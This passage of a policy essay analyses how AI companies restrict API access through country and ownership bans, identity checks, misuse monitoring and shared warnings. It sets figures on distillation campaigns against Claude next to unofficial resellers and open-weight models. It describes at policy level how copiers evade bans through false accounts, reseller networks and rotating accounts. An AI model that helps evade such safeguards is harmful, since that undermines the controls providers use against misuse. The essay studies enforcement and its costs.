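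A forbidden customer is also worth more to a model company than to a bank. By October 2026, Anthropic had turned away paid requests for trillions of tokens, the pieces of text by which companies bill, from developers who were copying Claude. It acknowledged losing a meaningful amount of revenue as a result, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens sent to it and $20 per million it writes, judging by a comparison in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At those list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million and $20 million, while SunFirst earned about $1.6 million from all its poker payments.

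Even if no rule required it, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to refuse customers who would copy its models, because they may become competitors. It has less to lose from a paying customer who uses the models to defraud others.

### The controls, from country lists to shared warnings

The simplest control is to restrict access by country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial resellers, explains that customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot use OpenAI's API directly and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. A company based in a restricted country could get around this by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were used for this purpose.

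Anthropic responded in September 2025 by adding an ownership test to its terms of service. It now refuses service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The company said it wanted to stop an adversary of the United States from advancing in AI, and that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology for military purposes (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025). OpenAI's products were already unavailable in China, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change when it called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales there. Anthropic's new step was to follow ownership across borders, as the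 US government later did in its rule on chips in overseas data centres.

A 50 percent ownership threshold is easy to apply but crude. It allows access for a firm with a 49 percent Chinese shareholder, even if that shareholder makes the decisions, and denies it to a European manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner, even if the manufacturer wants Claude only to answer customers' emails.

Ownership tests depend on identity checks, because an AI company can't tell who owns a customer that opens an account under a false name. By February 2026 Anthropic had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types that it said people exploited most often to set up false accounts.

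Use policies set out what an accepted customer may do, and many of their rules are the company's own. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to resell access, and Anthropic describes unauthorised copying as a violation of its terms of service. An AI company often writes the rule, looks for violations and decides on the penalty, whereas Congress had at least defined the offence when banks blocked payments to online casinos.

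Companies use software to check requests for violations. Some of it can block a request before the model answers, and some looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes. The customer may be able to keep using the model during the investigation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a hacker who stole a business's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have caught him, because the key belonged to a genuine customer. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they can't show how long the company usually takes to ban someone.

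The last control is sharing warnings. Anthropic passes technical signs of misuse to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and some of those firms have helped it identify copiers. Sharing matters because cloud companies also sell access to Claude, so a copier can spread its requests across accounts that no single firm can see in full. The poker companies' payment processors exploited a similar gap by moving from bank to bank.

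### How much copying the companies have found

Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who do it to a rival's model without permission. Anthropic has published most of the available figures:

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
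|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced February 2026 | more than 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | Announced February 2026 | more than 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | Announced February 2026 | more than 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | more than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | more than 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |

The three companies in the February announcement used about 24,000 false accounts in total. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the first count for Alibaba, and the broadcaster WDEZ gives the second. These two counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

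Subtracting the first count from the second is more useful. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count took place in May or later, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the copying more than tripled around the time Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba, or Anthropic had missed most of it when it made the accusation. Both possibilities are discouraging, because Anthropic was already closing accounts.

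New accounts are cheap to open. Many copiers bought access from resellers, and Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, mixing the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," the company wrote. A false account is as easy to replace as a poker company's sham florist, unlike the poker company's account at SunFirst, which was slow and expensive to arrange.

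By September 2026 Anthropic was accusing Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' live conversations to Claude and using its replies as training data. This would have been harder to detect because ordinary customers had written the requests. Some requests contained sensitive information, and the people who typed it presumably thought they were talking to a different company's model.

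These figures are Anthropic's own account of its competitors and cover only the campaigns it detected. Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, partly by matching account data to the public profiles of their staff, but outsiders cannot check those records. The three companies accused in February had not responded to the allegations when TechInformed reported on them. Google and OpenAI also said in February that Chinese companies were copying their models, which makes the general claim more believable, although all three accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

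### What the new defences have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data copiers were collecting fell by 90 to 99 percent. The company had closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began copying. If the figure is right, Anthropic's monitoring works far better than code-based blocking ever did in gambling.

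The figure covers only reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes out before its answer, which copiers value most. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower. Copiers who lose the full reasoning get a worse model, but in Anthropic's own test it kept most of the ability. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the problems on a standard coding benchmark, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent.

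Anthropic also counts only the data that copiers take from Claude. 许 reports the company's warning that copiers could move to models with weaker protection, and that a single company's defences might then achieve little. Like a bank, Anthropic can't measure this displacement from its own records. Independent researchers could learn more by asking several model companies for counts made the same way over the same months.

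### What unofficial resellers sell

Zhang and colleagues studied the resale market from the buyer's side. Among 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences, they found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92, or 23 percent, the code called at least one unofficial reseller. By searching for the resellers' addresses elsewhere, the researchers identified a total of 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them. Conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers after peer review.

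Most of the resellers would fail even a simple know-your-customer check. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and only one had a valid company registration. Four of the 17 have since closed. The sample comes from academic papers with public code, so it probably includes few resellers that mainly serve criminals or large-scale copiers.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether three popular resellers supplied the models they advertised. They sent the same questions to each reseller and to the official API and compared the answers. They also used a technique that identifies a model from its style of response. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed this identity test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent correctly through the official API, but about 37 percent through the resellers. The identity test gives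 probabilities rather than proof, and the researchers do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

These failures make resale a less serious gap in the controls than the number of resellers suggests. If a reseller passes off a cheaper model as GPT-5, its customer hasn't got around OpenAI's restrictions. Buyers also have nobody to complain to, much like Full Tilt's players when their balances turned out to be missing. The risk of paying for the wrong model should put off some people who need reliable results, although researchers still used resellers for 187 papers.

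### Lawful customers who lose access

Many of those researchers were doing legitimate work. Most were at institutions in places such as China, where companies restrict access, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself. A country list blocks a linguist in Shanghai along with a weapons laboratory. Most overblocking in gambling is unintended, but Anthropic has chosen to refuse everyone in the region, so a better filter wouldn't help the linguist.

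Automated monitoring can also block legitimate customers. Anthropic says that its filter against copiers wrongly stops fewer than one lawful request in 1,000, but a developer whose app sends 10,000 requests a day could still have up to ten wrongly stopped. The developer would also pay for them, because since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to discourage repeated attempts. It also tightens limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

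As with gambling payments, the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose the filter catches 90 percent of copying requests and wrongly stops one lawful request in 1,000. If copiers send one request in 100, about 90 percent of the blocked requests are theirs. If they send one in 10,000, their share falls to about 8 percent, and the rest of the blocked requests come from lawful customers.

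An error rate for requests is little help in estimating how often companies close accounts by mistake, and losing an account harms a business much more than having a request refused. To judge how many of the tens of thousands of closed accounts belonged to innocent customers, outsiders would also need to know how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many got their accounts back.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, because a model company, unlike a cloud provider, has to examine what customers write. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and it could presumably identify customers who had broken no rule in the same way.

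### Open-weight models as the main substitute

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. In a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency partly blamed publicly available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency therefore sees attackers using both of the main ways around an API block, but it gave no figures for how many use each.

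Open-weight models are the more serious problem for enforcement. A model company can close a reseller's accounts, but anyone who has downloaded a model's files doesn't need an account. People without suitable computers can rent them, or pay one of many hosting companies to run the model. Hosting companies are also intermediaries and could refuse customers, but those customers can take the same files elsewhere.

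How much this weakens a block depends on how good the open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days they trail closed models. For each open-weight model, he found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

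The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's files on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. For a block on API access, the initial 64 days matter more than the current gap. Even if Anthropic had perfectly enforced its restrictions on Claude Fable 5.1 from its release around 1 September, a blocked user could have downloaded a model with a similar score 64 days later.

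Other measures give longer delays:

- **Epoch AI:** Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model capability.
- **Public and private tests:** *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones.

Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how useful the models are. Raschka notes that model companies may also have stronger unreleased models, but blocking API access has no effect on those.

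The gap used to be a much bigger obstacle. Llama 2, an open-weight model, scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on a set of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis compared. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so a blocked customer may save money by switching.

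In the formula for net reduction, *b* × (1 − *d*), a good open-weight model brings *d* close to 1 for any task it can do. Suppose an AI company blocks 90 percent of the people who want help writing scam emails. If 95 percent of those blocked can get equally good emails from an open-weight model, the net reduction is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent. For a task that only the newest closed models can do, *d* may stay near zero for a few months. Blocking API access therefore does little to prevent misuse that was already possible with last year's models, but it can delay the most advanced kinds. The delay is valuable if others use it, for example to repair the software that attackers would have exploited.

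Copying may also shorten the delay. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which made the best open-weight model, Kimi, of copying Claude. If Anthropic is right that copying has helped Chinese developers keep up, its failure to enforce its rule against copying has given blocked users a better substitute with weaker safeguards. Moonshot also has its own researchers and computing power, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

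The next open-weight models will give some indication, because their lag should grow if copying was important and Anthropic's new defences hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days at release, compared with 95 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. But Moonshot put it on sale only eleven days after Anthropic announced its results, and had probably collected most of the training data before the defences took full effect.
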